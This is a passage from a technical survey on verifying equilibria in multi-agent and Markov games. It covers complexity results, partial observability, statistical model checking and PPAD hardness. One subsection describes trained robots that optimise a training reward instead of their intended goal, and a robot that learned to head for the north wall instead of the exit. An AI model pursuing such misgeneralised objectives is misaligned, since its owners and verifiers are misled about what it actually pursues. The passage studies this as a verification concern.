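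Ranked preferences like these can require infinite memory. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2011) shows this with a one-player game that has two states. Suppose a robot earns 1 in every round at its workstation and nothing at its charger, and its logical goal is to visit the charger infinitely often. Charging every tenth round gives an average of 0.9, and charging every thousandth gives 0.999. If the robot works for one round before the first charge, two before the second, three before the third and so on, its average tends to 1 and it still charges infinitely often, but it has to count without limit. Any finite-memory policy has a longest working period, which the robot could extend to raise its average, so with finite memory even this one-agent game has no equilibrium.

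This breaks the usual proof, which describes an equilibrium by a run that eventually repeats and finite-memory policies for punishing deviators. Here the best run never repeats, and the punishers can need infinite memory if they have to both block an agent's logical goal and keep its average reward as low as possible.

Gutierrez, Murano and colleagues therefore look only for finite-memory equilibria with a tolerance ε. In such an equilibrium, no agent can, by deviating, achieve a logical goal it now misses, or raise its average reward by ε or more without giving up its logical goal. With ε = 0.01, charging every 101st round is good enough. Deciding whether such an equilibrium exists with a given LTL property is 2EXPTIME-complete, even though a deviating agent may use infinite memory. Wooldridge and colleagues report that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete if the logical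 goal only requires some condition to recur infinitely often. The tolerance has to be small compared with the rewards at stake. In the warehouse, both robots standing still forever is also an equilibrium for any ε above 1/6.

Preferences can also go beyond success and failure by grading satisfaction. In Objective LTL, an agent has several LTL formulas and maximises a whole number that depends on which of them are satisfied. In the related logic LTL[F], each run gets a score between 0 and 1. Wooldridge and colleagues report that the main equilibrium problems for both are 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as for ordinary LTL goals. The complexity cannot be lower because ordinary LTL is a special case. The grades add little to it because three formulas, for example, have only eight combinations, while the automaton for a single formula can be doubly exponentially large.

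### Social welfare

A designer may also want to know how well the agents do as a group. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues study two measures for average-reward games: the sum of all agents' payoffs and the payoff of the worst-off agent. In the warehouse, the sum is 1/3 if both robots keep shipping and zero if both stand still. The two measures can rank outcomes differently. For example, payoffs of 0.9 and 0 have a higher sum than payoffs of 0.4 and 0.4, but the worst-off agent gets 0 instead of 0.4.

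Deciding whether some equilibrium satisfies a given property and has welfare above or below a threshold is PSPACE-complete for LTL properties and NP-complete for GR(1) properties, the same as without the welfare condition. When welfare is the sum of the agents' payoffs, the proof adds a dummy agent that has no influence on the game and whose reward in each state is the total of the others' rewards. The bound on welfare then becomes a bound on the dummy's payoff.

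Repeating the check with different thresholds finds the highest or lowest welfare among the equilibria that satisfy the property. For ten agents with rewards between 0 and 1, the sum lies between 0 and 10, so halving the interval ten times finds the answer to within 0.01. Logical goals have no payoffs to add, so *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2025) instead counts the agents whose goals hold.

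### Which results carry over to games with chance

The table lists the computational complexity of E-Nash for each preference format. In the last column, logical goals must hold almost surely, rewards are expected averages, and agents have unlimited memory.

| Agents' preferences | Property | Without chance | With chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | LTL | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
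| GR(1) | GR(1) | Fixed-parameter tractable | In 2EXPTIME |
| Average reward | Payoff limits or GR(1) | NP-complete | Undecidable |
| Average reward | LTL | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |
| Average reward ranked below an LTL goal | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete (finite memory, tolerance ε) | Not established |
| Graded LTL | Payoff threshold | 2EXPTIME-complete | Not established |
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

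In games with chance, restricting the agents' goals does not make verification easier unless the property being checked is restricted too. The lower bound for Markov games with LTL properties holds even for one agent whose goal is always true. Such a goal can be written as a safety goal or in GR(1), so the bound applies to both. The general algorithm for Markov games covers GR(1), but Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues prove their faster result only for games without chance.

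The two-counter proof shows that the problem is undecidable for average rewards, since a payoff at the end of the game is a special case of an average reward. For the approximate version with stationary policies, *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* first replaces the average reward with a discounted one.

*Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games* (2026) studies logical goals combined with average rewards in stochastic games, but only for two opposing players. It also describes an objective that either player can pursue optimally without memory when playing alone, but that requires infinite memory against an opponent. An objective that needs only finite memory in single-agent tests may therefore need infinite memory in a game.

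A different attitude to risk can make the problem decidable again. Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2025), in *Finding equilibria*, consider an agent offered either one dollar or a 1-in-40 chance of 40 dollars. The expected payoffs are equal, but real agents may prefer one or the other. A standard formula from finance values a random payoff $X$ at

$$-\frac{1}{\rho} \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\rho X}\right],$$

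where a positive $\rho$ means that the agent is cautious. The lottery is worth about 25 cents to an agent with $\rho = 0.1$ and about 8.50 dollars to one with $\rho = -0.1$. With such agents, deciding whether an equilibrium meets given payoff limits is still undecidable.

The problem becomes NP-complete if every agent is either an extreme pessimist, who counts only the worst payoff that has positive probability, or an extreme optimist, who counts only the best. If all are extreme optimists, it can be solved in polynomial time. These results hold for any number of agents and unlimited memory, in turn-based games whose payoffs depend on the final state. Exact probabilities no longer matter to the agents, so a game cannot encode a counter's value in them. If success pays 1 and failure 0, an extreme pessimist is satisfied exactly when success has probability 1. An extreme optimist is a reasonable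 model of a hacker who can keep trying until an attack works.

### When the stated preferences are wrong

All these checks take the agents' preferences as given. Wooldridge and colleagues consider agents that act on goals delegated by their owners. A trained agent has no written goal, so the verifier has to attribute one, which may differ from the reward used in training.

In the warehouse, a robot earns a reward of 1 for every round it spends at its loading point, and only the logical goal requires it to take items to the exit. If the developers train the robots on the reward alone, a robot does best by staying at its loading point forever, which gives an average reward of 1 instead of 1/6. A verifier that assumes these robots have the ranked preferences would correctly find an equilibrium in which both keep shipping, but the trained robots have no incentive to play it.

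Even the exact training reward may not describe what an agent pursues later. If the exit was by the north wall in every training layout, a robot rewarded for reaching the exit may have learned to head for the north wall. We can partially test the attributed preferences by computing how much each agent could gain under them by changing its policy. A large possible gain means that the attribution is wrong or that training fell short of the best response. A small gain is only weak evidence that the attribution is right, because many preferences fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward that is always zero makes every policy optimal.

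If the verifier knows an agent's objectives but not their relative weights, it can account for all positive weights at once. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, study cases such as traffic signals that balance throughput against fairness, with different weights at rush hour. They define a Pareto-Nash equilibrium as a joint policy from which no agent can improve one of its objectives without worsening another. For Markov games with a fixed number of rounds, they prove that these are exactly the Nash equilibria that arise from some choice of positive weights. A property that holds in every Pareto-Nash equilibrium therefore holds in every Nash equilibrium, whatever the positive weights are. This doesn't cover an agent that pursues an objective missing from the verifier's list.

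## What if the agents, or the verifier, know only part of the game?

Most of the results so far assume that every agent sees the full state of the game and that the verifier knows every transition probability. If the agents see different parts of the state, the existence of an equilibrium is undecidable for three or more agents, even in games without chance. If the verifier doesn't know the probabilities, it can estimate them by sampling, and its conclusions hold with a stated confidence. But runs of the agents' current policies give information only about those policies. To check for an equilibrium, the verifier also needs data on situations that the agents normally avoid.

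### Acting on a partial view

Suppose the sender cannot see whether its blocks arrive. After three rounds in which both agents communicated, the probability that all three blocks have arrived is 0.729. The probabilities that the game is instead in $s_0$, $s_1$ or $s_2$ are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081. The sender has observed the same things in all four cases, so it has to infer from its history which state the game might be in.

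An agent that needs certainty can keep a list of every state that fits its history. A game with 30 states has about a billion possible lists, so a partial view can require much more computation even when one agent faces one opponent. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (2007) considers games whose states are all listed in the input. Deciding whether a player can force such a game into a target state is P-complete with a full view and EXPTIME-complete with a partial one.

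Logics of knowledge add an operator K to temporal logic. The formula $K_{sender}\,delivered$ holds if the data has arrived in every history that the sender cannot distinguish from the actual one. After the three rounds it is false, even if all the blocks have arrived. It becomes true if the receiver sends an acknowledgement that gets through. But the network can also lose acknowledgements, so the receiver doesn't know that the sender knows, and $K_{receiver}\,K_{sender}\,delivered$ is still false. If the sender replies and the reply arrives, that formula becomes true, but the sender doesn't know that the reply arrived. No finite number of messages makes all such nested formulas true. This matters if the two agents must switch to another channel in the same round, because each needs to be sure that the other will switch too.

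Verification tools rarely cover games in which the agents or the verifier have only partial information. Parker's *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* lists knowledge operators and partial views among the open challenges for Markov games.

### Planning for a team

Partial views cause difficulty even when all agents have the same goal. In a cooperative team, the agents receive the same reward and a planner chooses all their policies in advance, but during play each agent sees only its own observations. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved that deciding whether a team of two or more agents can reach a given expected reward is NEXP-complete when runs have fewer rounds than the game has states. NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, lies between EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME. For a single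 agent, the same problem is P-complete with a full view and PSPACE-complete with a partial one. Since P is provably smaller than NEXP, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for teams.

A team's best joint policy is also a Nash equilibrium, because no agent can raise the shared reward by changing only its own policy. Deciding whether some equilibrium reaches a given reward is therefore just as hard as deciding whether any joint policy does.

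The number of policies grows very quickly with the number of rounds. If an agent makes one of two observations after each round, it can have 31 different histories over five rounds and 1,023 over ten. If it also has two actions, it has about two billion deterministic policies for five rounds and about $10^{308}$ for ten. A single agent can replace its history with a probability for each state, like the four probabilities above. This is not enough for a team member, because its best action also depends on what the others will do, and they act on histories it has not seen.

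Bernstein and colleagues' proof uses a tiling puzzle with a square board, a set of tiles and rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. The game picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names the tile for its square. The team loses reward if the agents name different tiles for the same square or incompatible tiles for neighbouring squares. Neither agent knows the other's square, so they can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both answer from the same correct tiling of the whole board. Forty bits can identify any square on a board with about a trillion squares, so even a short game can require the team to agree on a trillion tiles.

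The game stores only one bit of each square, because storing both squares in full would require exponentially many states. At the end, the agents must repeat their squares. An agent that misreports its square risks a penalty, because it doesn't know which bit the game stored.

If the number of rounds is unlimited, planning is undecidable. The conference version of *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* points out that this follows from the case of a single agent with a partial view.

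### Agents that forget

A team whose members cannot share observations resembles a single player that plays every member's role but forgets, in each role, what it saw in the others. Such a player does not have perfect recall, the ability to remember everything it has observed and done. Koller and Megiddo (1992) proved that deciding whether a player without perfect recall can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard, even in a two-player game with exactly opposed interests. For games with perfect recall, their algorithm takes time polynomial in the size of the game tree. The tree lists every possible course of play, so it can be exponentially larger than the Markov game it describes.

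Suppose a robot must turn at the second of two identical junctions but cannot remember whether it has passed the first. It fails if it always turns or always goes straight. If it goes straight with probability $x$ each time, it succeeds with probability $x(1-x)$, which is at most 1/4. Repeated choices of this kind can produce any polynomial. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) uses this to show that the problem is ∃R-complete for a single player, which makes it as hard as solving systems of polynomial equations and inequalities. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) proves that deciding whether a Nash equilibrium exists in such games is also ∃R-hard. These results apply to trained agents whose networks have no memory, or too little to record everything relevant.

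### Why three agents differ from two

In *Imperfect Information in Reactive Modules Games*, Gutierrez, Perelli and Wooldridge study equilibria in games without chance. Each agent controls some on-off variables, sees some of the others, and has an LTL goal. The agents use deterministic policies with finite memory. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is 2EXPTIME-complete for two agents, the same as with full visibility. With three or more agents, this problem is undecidable, and so are E-Nash and A-Nash.

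The tiling puzzle helps explain the difference. Without a limit on the number of rounds, the board can be infinite. The environment can then reveal a square to an agent through the timing of two signals alone. The wait before the first signal gives the column, and the wait between the two gives the row. Two agents have the same square if their signals come in the same rounds, and neighbouring squares if some of the signals come one round apart, so a short LTL formula φ can state the rules of the puzzle. No algorithm can decide, for every set of tiles, whether the set can cover an infinite board. The problem is still undecidable if the pattern has to repeat, as it must for agents with finite memory.

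To turn this into a question about equilibria, make the environment the third agent, with the goal ¬φ. Give each of the other two agents an extra bit, $a$ or $b$, and these goals:

$$\varphi \vee (a \leftrightarrow b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \varphi \vee \neg(a \leftrightarrow b).$$

If φ fails, exactly one of the two agents misses its goal, and that agent can achieve its goal by flipping its bit. Every equilibrium therefore satisfies φ. In an equilibrium, the environment misses its own goal and cannot reach it by changing its policy, so the two agents' policies satisfy φ whatever the environment does. Conversely, any pair of policies that guarantees φ gives an equilibrium, so an algorithm for equilibria would also solve the infinite tiling puzzle.

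In a two-agent game, an equilibrium exists in exactly three cases:

- some run achieves both goals;
- each agent can block the other's goal;
- one agent can block the other's goal with a policy that still allows a run on which its own goal holds.

When there are only two agents, blocking one takes only the other, which doesn't have to coordinate with a partner that sees something different. With three agents, blocking one may take the other two, and those two may see different things. Peterson and Reif identified this obstacle in 1979. In *Information Tracking in Distributed Games*, Berwanger and Kaiser (2010) summarise Peterson and Reif's result as showing that infinite games in which two or more players have imperfect information are unsolvable.

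### A partial way around undecidability

In games without chance, a deviating agent can work out a successful sequence of actions in advance, without seeing anything, because the others' deterministic policies are fixed. Gutierrez and colleagues use this to prove that letting agents see more never removes an equilibrium, so every equilibrium of a game with partial views is also an equilibrium of the same game with full visibility. An algorithm can check the full-visibility game. If a property holds in all of that game's equilibria, it holds in all equilibria of the original game. If the property fails in one of them, the check is inconclusive, because that equilibrium may not exist in the original game.

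Gutierrez and colleagues give an example in which a casino repeatedly chooses a side of a coin and a player guesses it. Each wants to win infinitely often. If the player can see the coin, there is an equilibrium in which the player always wins. If the player can't see it, both win infinitely often in every equilibrium. A verifier that wrongly assumed the player could see the coin would therefore find an equilibrium in which the casino always loses, which cannot occur in the real game.

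This method doesn't carry over to Markov games. Suppose the environment tosses a coin and an agent's goal is to name the result with probability one. If the agent cannot see the coin, always naming heads is an equilibrium, because no policy achieves the goal. If it can see the coin, it gains by naming the side it sees, so greater visibility removes the equilibrium.

### Restrictions that make the problem easier

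Equilibrium checking is decidable if one can rank the agents so that each sees everything the agents below it see. For deterministic policies and $k$ different views, *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020) gives an algorithm that decides whether an equilibrium exists in time bounded by a tower of $k+1$ exponentials. For two views, a bound of $2^{2^{2^n}}$ is about $10^{77}$ steps at $n = 3$.

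It also helps if all actions are public, so that agents gain no new private information during play. In battleships, for example, players hide their ships but see every shot. Belardinelli, Lomuscio, Murano and Rubin studied properties that combine what agents know with what they can achieve. They proved that, if agents remember everything they observe, checking such properties is undecidable in general but 2EXPTIME-complete when all actions are public.

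Another option is to limit the agents' memory. In the games of Gutierrez and colleagues, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is PSPACE-complete if each policy has only polynomially many internal states. The problem is NEXP-complete for stationary policies, because such a policy can respond differently to every combination of visible variables, and 30 variables have about a billion combinations. It is EXPSPACE-complete if agents ignore what they see and follow fixed sequences of actions.

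Team planning becomes easier if the agents don't affect one another's surroundings. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) proves that the planning problem is NP-complete if each agent's part of the state depends only on that agent's actions, each agent observes only its own part, and the observations together reveal the full state. Two robots can meet these conditions if they survey separate fields, but not if they share a corridor.

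Garrido-Merchán explains that a planner can treat the team as a single coordinator if its members share part of their histories. The coordinator uses the shared information to choose how each agent responds to its private observations. Another exact method tracks the joint probabilities of the hidden states and private histories, but it works only if the planner knows the transition and observation probabilities.

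### Estimating probabilities from runs

Suppose a verifier can run the sender and receiver but doesn't know how often the network loses blocks. It can run them $n$ times for ten rounds each and count how often the transfer finishes. This method is called statistical model checking. If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ the observed frequency, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$P(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

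To estimate $p$ within 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.01, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.01)}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 26{,}492.$$

Halving the error to 0.005 quadruples the number of runs to about 106,000. Keeping the original error and raising the confidence to 99.99 per cent increases it only to about 49,500. The number of states does not appear in the formula, so the method works for systems far too large for ordinary model checking.

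The calculation assumes that the verifier fixes $n$ in advance. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) found that many published methods instead collect some data, compute an interval, and collect more if the interval is too wide. These methods reuse the full error allowance at every check, which invalidates their proofs. With a 1 per cent allowance at each of 20 checks, the total chance of an error can be as high as 20 per cent. The paper uses intervals that remain valid however often the verifier checks the data. Its tool also needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best, partly because Hoeffding's bound is conservative. These results are for single agents.

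Samples alone are not enough to verify properties without a time limit. Suppose two robots never crash in one model, but in another they have a one-in-a-billion chance of crashing each round. A few thousand short runs would almost certainly look the same in both models, but over an infinite run the probability of a crash is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Kueffner and colleagues therefore assume that the verifier knows which transitions are possible, or at least a lower bound on the probability of any possible transition.

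### Deviations that nobody sampled

The 26,492 runs certify a probability for one joint policy in one environment. To determine whether that joint policy is an equilibrium, the verifier must also know what each agent could gain by acting differently.

Suppose the receiver could earn a large extra reward by idling and communicating in one particular pattern for 20 rounds. If its current policy never produces this pattern, running that policy will never reveal the reward. A receiver acting at random would produce the pattern about once in a million attempts, so 26,492 random attempts would have about a 97.5 per cent chance of missing it.

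Testing every alternative policy isn't feasible either, because there are far too many. Estimating the transition probabilities takes much less work. A game with 100 states and two agents with three actions each has only 900 combinations of a state and a joint action. Once the verifier has good estimates for all 900, it can compute the best response without running that policy. But the samples must include combinations that the agents' current policies never produce.

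### Checking every game within the error margins

*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) allows each transition probability to lie anywhere in an interval. It adds a player, called nature, that chooses the values and works against the agents.

For example, if the network loses 10 per cent of about 6,600 blocks, then by Hoeffding's inequality the loss rate is between 0.08 and 0.12 with 99 per cent confidence. For a pair that always communicates, the worst case is a loss rate of 0.12 in every round. Delivery within ten rounds then has probability 0.991, so a requirement of 0.95 is met for every loss rate in the interval.

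A robust equilibrium must be an equilibrium for all values in the intervals. A robust equilibrium may not exist, even if every individual game has an equilibrium. Suppose an agent chooses between a route that succeeds with probability 0.5 and another whose success probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The second route is better if its probability is 0.6, and the first is better if it is 0.4, so no policy is best in both cases. Choosing by a fair coin toss gives a success probability at most 0.05 below the best, so it is a robust equilibrium with a tolerance of 0.05.

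To find robust equilibria with a tolerance ε, He and Parker first compute candidates, assuming that nature minimises the agents' total payoff. For each candidate, they then compute the most that either agent could gain by deviating, using the values in the intervals that most favour the deviation. They keep the candidate only if this gain is at most ε. The check covers every deviation in the model. Like Kueffner and colleagues, they assume that the verifier knows which transitions are possible.

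The implementation handles two players. In the benchmarks, the robust check took at most about twice as long as the ordinary one when the players had opposed goals, but it was often much slower when their goals were different but not opposed. In one game, two robots tried to reach their destinations without crashing. Allowing an error of 0.01 in each uncertain transition probability increased the running time from 9 seconds to 48 minutes and lowered the sum of the robots' success probabilities from 0.49 to a guaranteed 0.40.

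### Guarantees from samples

In *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026), the algorithm also collects the data. A central learner controls both agents and steers them towards combinations of states and actions it has not sampled enough. It keeps a set of transition probabilities that fit the data, and stops once this set is small enough. With high probability, it then returns either an approximate equilibrium or a proof that the game has no exact stationary equilibrium.

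The second outcome is possible in games like the snowball game. A runner trying to maximise the chance of getting home can bring it as close to 1 as they like but never reach 1, so there is always a slightly better policy. The algorithm may still return an approximate equilibrium, because approximate equilibria always exist. If an exact stationary equilibrium exists, the total payoff of the approximate one is at most ε below that of the best exact one.

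The number of runs needed is at most about

$$\frac{R_{\max}^2\, H^4\, |S|^2\, |A|}{p_{\text{reach}}\, \varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in a round, $H$ the number of rounds in a run, $|S|$ the number of states and $|A|$ the number of joint actions. The last quantity, $p_{\text{reach}}$, is the lowest probability with which the learner can reach any relevant combination of state and joint action. For 100 states, nine joint actions, ten rounds, rewards of at most 1, $p_{\text{reach}} = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 900 billion runs. This is a worst-case bound, and many games may need far fewer.

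A developer can control both agents in a simulator. If the agents belong to different owners, the verifier may only be able to watch them, and may never see the combinations of actions that would occur if one agent deviated.

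## Which equilibria of a Markov game can be computed efficiently?

Every finite Markov game with discounted rewards, the usual setting of reinforcement learning, has a stationary Nash equilibrium. Finding one is feasible when two agents have exactly opposed interests, but PPAD-hard in general. Finding a stationary equilibrium remains PPAD-hard even if a mediator may coordinate the agents' actions, but coordinated equilibria are easy to compute if policies may change from round to round. In most games, computing one equilibrium is not enough to verify that a property holds in all equilibria.

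Membership is much easier than for LTL goals, because the verifier can compute each agent's best response to the others' stationary policies in polynomial time.

### Two agents with opposed interests

Suppose an intruder tries one of two doors in each round, and a guard watches one. If they choose different doors, the intruder gets in and the game ends with a reward of 1 for the intruder and −1 for the guard. If both choose the left door, the guard catches the intruder and the game ends with no reward for either. If both choose the right door, the intruder escapes and tries again in the next round. The discount factor is 0.9.

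Let $v$ be the value of the game, the highest expected return that the intruder can guarantee. A single round is then a one-shot game with these payoffs to the intruder:

| | Guard watches left | Guard watches right |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder tries left | 0 | 1 |
| Intruder tries right | 1 | $0.9v$ |

The value of this one-shot game is $1/(2 - 0.9v)$. Value iteration, which Shapley introduced in 1953, starts from a guess such as $v = 0$ and repeatedly replaces it with the value of the one-shot game. Here the successive guesses are 0.5, 0.645, 0.705, 0.732 and so on, approaching 0.760. At this limit, the intruder tries the right door about 76 per cent of the time, because meeting the guard there only delays the intruder.

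In a game with more states, the algorithm keeps one guess per state and solves a small linear program for each state in every pass. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor $\gamma$. If rewards are between −1 and 1, the error falls below 0.01 after 66 passes for $\gamma = 0.9$ and after 917 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

The method depends on every one-shot zero-sum game between two agents having a single value, the same in all its equilibria. If the one-shot game is not zero-sum, it may have several equilibria with different payoffs, and then there is no single value to carry back to the previous round. The zero-sum condition doesn't help with three agents, because any two-agent game becomes a three-agent zero-sum game if we add a dummy agent that does nothing and receives minus the sum of the others' rewards.

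Value iteration also requires payoffs that add up round by round. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) drops this requirement for games between two opponents, which allows, for example, a bonus for visiting many different states. Each agent improves its own policy by small gradient steps, with an extra term in the objective that stops the policies from cycling. The number of steps needed for an approximate equilibrium is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$.

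### General games are hard with a single state

A Markov game with one state is a one-shot game played repeatedly. Its stationary Nash equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the one-shot game, so finding a stationary Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even with two agents.

Accepting approximate equilibria helps only a little. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, every joint policy is an equilibrium with tolerance 1, since no agent can gain more than that by deviating. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best polynomial-time algorithms achieve a tolerance of about 0.31 for two agents and 0.5 for three. An agent that could gain 31 per cent of the payoff range has a strong reason to deviate, so this guarantee is of little use to a verifier.

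Equilibria with smaller tolerances cannot be computed efficiently under PPAD-ETH, the assumption that the hardest problems in PPAD take nearly exponential time. Rubinstein showed in 2016 that, under this assumption, some fixed tolerance requires quasi-polynomial time even for two agents. Deng and colleagues extended this to every tolerance below 1 if the number of agents is large enough. Recent preprints by OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude present refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a better-known related assumption, based on faster algorithms for logical satisfiability. Deng and colleagues note that the reported speed-up is too small to contradict PPAD-ETH directly.

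### Coordinating agents in a one-shot game

*Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (D'Andrea and Light, 2026) considers a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both earn 1 if their choices differ and nothing otherwise. The game has three Nash equilibria. In two, one agent plays 0, the other plays 1, and both earn 1. In the third, the agents each toss a fair coin and earn 1/2 on average.

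A mediator could instead toss a coin to decide which agent plays 0 and which plays 1. Both agents then always earn 1, and neither is tied to one role. This distribution over joint actions is a coarse correlated equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by opting out in advance and playing a fixed action while the others follow the mediator. A correlated equilibrium meets a stricter condition, that no agent gains by deviating even after seeing the action the mediator recommends to it.

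Both kinds are easy to compute in a one-shot game. Let $x(a)$ be the probability of the joint action $a$, and $u_i(a)$ the payoff it gives agent $i$. The coarse condition is

$$\sum_a x(a)\,u_i(a) \;\ge\; \sum_a x(a)\,u_i(b, a^{-i}) \qquad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and action } b,$$

where $(b, a^{-i})$ is the joint action $a$ with agent $i$'s part replaced by $b$. These inequalities are linear in the unknowns $x(a)$, so a linear program can find a solution. Two agents with 100 actions each give 10,000 unknowns and 200 inequalities, which is a small problem for current software. A Nash equilibrium must also make $x(a)$ a product of separate probabilities, one for each agent, and products of unknowns are not linear.

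### Stationary coordination in a Markov game

A stationary coarse correlated equilibrium of a Markov game has one distribution over joint actions for each state, and the mediator draws from it afresh at every visit. In *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved that finding one is PPAD-hard, even approximately, and even with only two agents who take turns and a discount factor of 1/2. The approximation error that the result allows depends on where the equilibrium condition has to hold. Returns are scaled so that a reward of 1 in every round gives a return of 1, $S$ is the number of states, and $c$ is a constant.

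| No agent gains more than the tolerance | Tolerance | Status in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| From any state (a "perfect" equilibrium) | A constant | PPAD-hard |
| On average over the starting states | $c/S$ | PPAD-hard |
| On average over the starting states | A constant | PPAD-hard if the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture is true |

When agents take turns, the mediator has nothing to coordinate within a state, because only one agent's action affects the rewards and the next state. It cannot link actions in different states either, because it draws afresh at every visit. Every stationary coarse correlated equilibrium therefore has the same effect as independent policies that form a Nash equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues only had to prove that finding Nash equilibria is hard in these games to show that finding stationary coarse correlated equilibria is hard too.

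Their proof encodes a circuit in the game. Each node of the circuit has a value between 0 and 1, and each gate puts a condition on its output, for example that it equals the sum of the two inputs, capped at 1. The circuit may contain loops, so the values can't always be computed one gate at a time. Values that approximately satisfy all the gates always exist, but finding them is PPAD-complete. In the game, a node's value becomes the probability that an agent plays action 1 in a certain state. Each gate is represented by a few states, with rewards chosen so that an agent whose probability violates the gate's condition could gain by changing that probability.

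The conjecture matters when the condition only has to hold on average over the starting states, because an agent's mistake in one state then contributes roughly $1/S$ of the total. A tolerance of $c/S$ is too small to allow a violated gate, but a constant tolerance allows a small fraction of the gates to fail. The conjecture states that finding values is PPAD-hard even then. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) gives an exact version, in which any set of gates up to a fixed fraction of the circuit may fail.

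### When one agent controls every transition

The 2022 proof left open whether the problem is easier in games where coordination has a real effect. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games with a Single Controller* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, July 2026) answered this using games in which both agents affect the rewards but only one, the controller, affects which state comes next. In these games, coarse correlated equilibria no longer have to be Nash equilibria, but finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is still PPAD-complete with two agents, two actions each and a fixed discount factor.

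A small game adapted from part of the proof shows how incentives can determine a probability even when the agents coordinate. It has an exit and one main state, in which the controller and a follower each choose 0 or 1.

- The follower earns 1 if the two choices match.
- The controller earns 1 if the follower chooses 1.
- If the controller chooses 1, the game moves to the exit, where the controller earns 1/2 in every later round. If it chooses 0, the game stays in the main state.

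Suppose the follower chooses 1 with probability $p$ at every visit. Staying forever is worth $p$ per round to the controller, and the exit is worth 1/2. If $p$ is above 1/2, the controller always stays by choosing 0, so the follower does best by choosing 0. If $p$ is below 1/2, the controller leaves at once by choosing 1, so the follower does best by choosing 1. Both cases contradict the assumed $p$, so $p$ must be 1/2 in equilibrium.

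The agents can still coordinate if a mediator tosses one coin and tells both to choose 0 or both to choose 1. They then match every time, whereas with independent coin tosses they would match only half the time. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, and $p$ is still exactly 1/2. In circuit terms, this game is a NOT gate whose output is connected to its own input. The full proof connects many gates in this way, and a stationary equilibrium has to satisfy all of them at once.

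Farina and colleagues' results depend on the tolerance in much the same way as those for turn-taking. Hardness is unconditional at a constant tolerance if the condition must hold from every state, and at a tolerance that shrinks polynomially with the size of the game if it must hold only on average. Hardness at a constant tolerance on average again requires the conjecture. With averaging, a loss in one state could also cancel the follower's gain from matching better in another, so Farina and colleagues give the controller a small bonus for mismatches to solve this problem.

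Single-controller games are easy to solve when only the other agents affect the rewards, because an algorithm can solve a one-shot game in each state and then a Markov decision process for the controller. The problem is also easy if the mediator may draw one random number at the start and use it throughout the game. That number links the agents' actions in different states, so the result is not a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium in the sense used here.

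### The conjecture is now a theorem

Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proposed the PCP for PPAD conjecture in 2016. OpenAI proved it in September 2026, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* lists the result as a quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD. "Quasilinear" means the translation makes the circuit only slightly larger, so lower bounds on running time carry over almost unchanged.

Daskalakis and colleagues state the conjecture for one kind of circuit and Farina and colleagues for another, but *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) proves that the versions are equivalent, so both constant-tolerance results now hold without assuming the conjecture. Some papers still present their results as conditional on it. For example, *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) does so for its theorem about a matching market,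 although it cites OpenAI's proof. All these results still rely on the belief that PPAD-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

### Policies that may change over time

In the controller's game, suppose both agents choose 0 in odd-numbered rounds and 1 in even-numbered rounds. With a discount factor of 1/2, staying in round 1 leads to a continuation worth 0.75 to the controller, compared with 0.5 for exiting. In round 2, the continuation from staying would be worth only 0.375, so the controller exits. The follower always matches the controller's action. Neither agent can gain by deviating, and neither needs to randomize.

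An algorithm can find equilibrium policies that depend on the round number by backward induction. It solves a one-shot game for each state in the last round, uses the resulting payoffs as continuation values for the round before, and so on back to the start. The choices in the example flip between 0 and 1 at every step, which is possible under a policy that depends on the round number but not under a stationary one.

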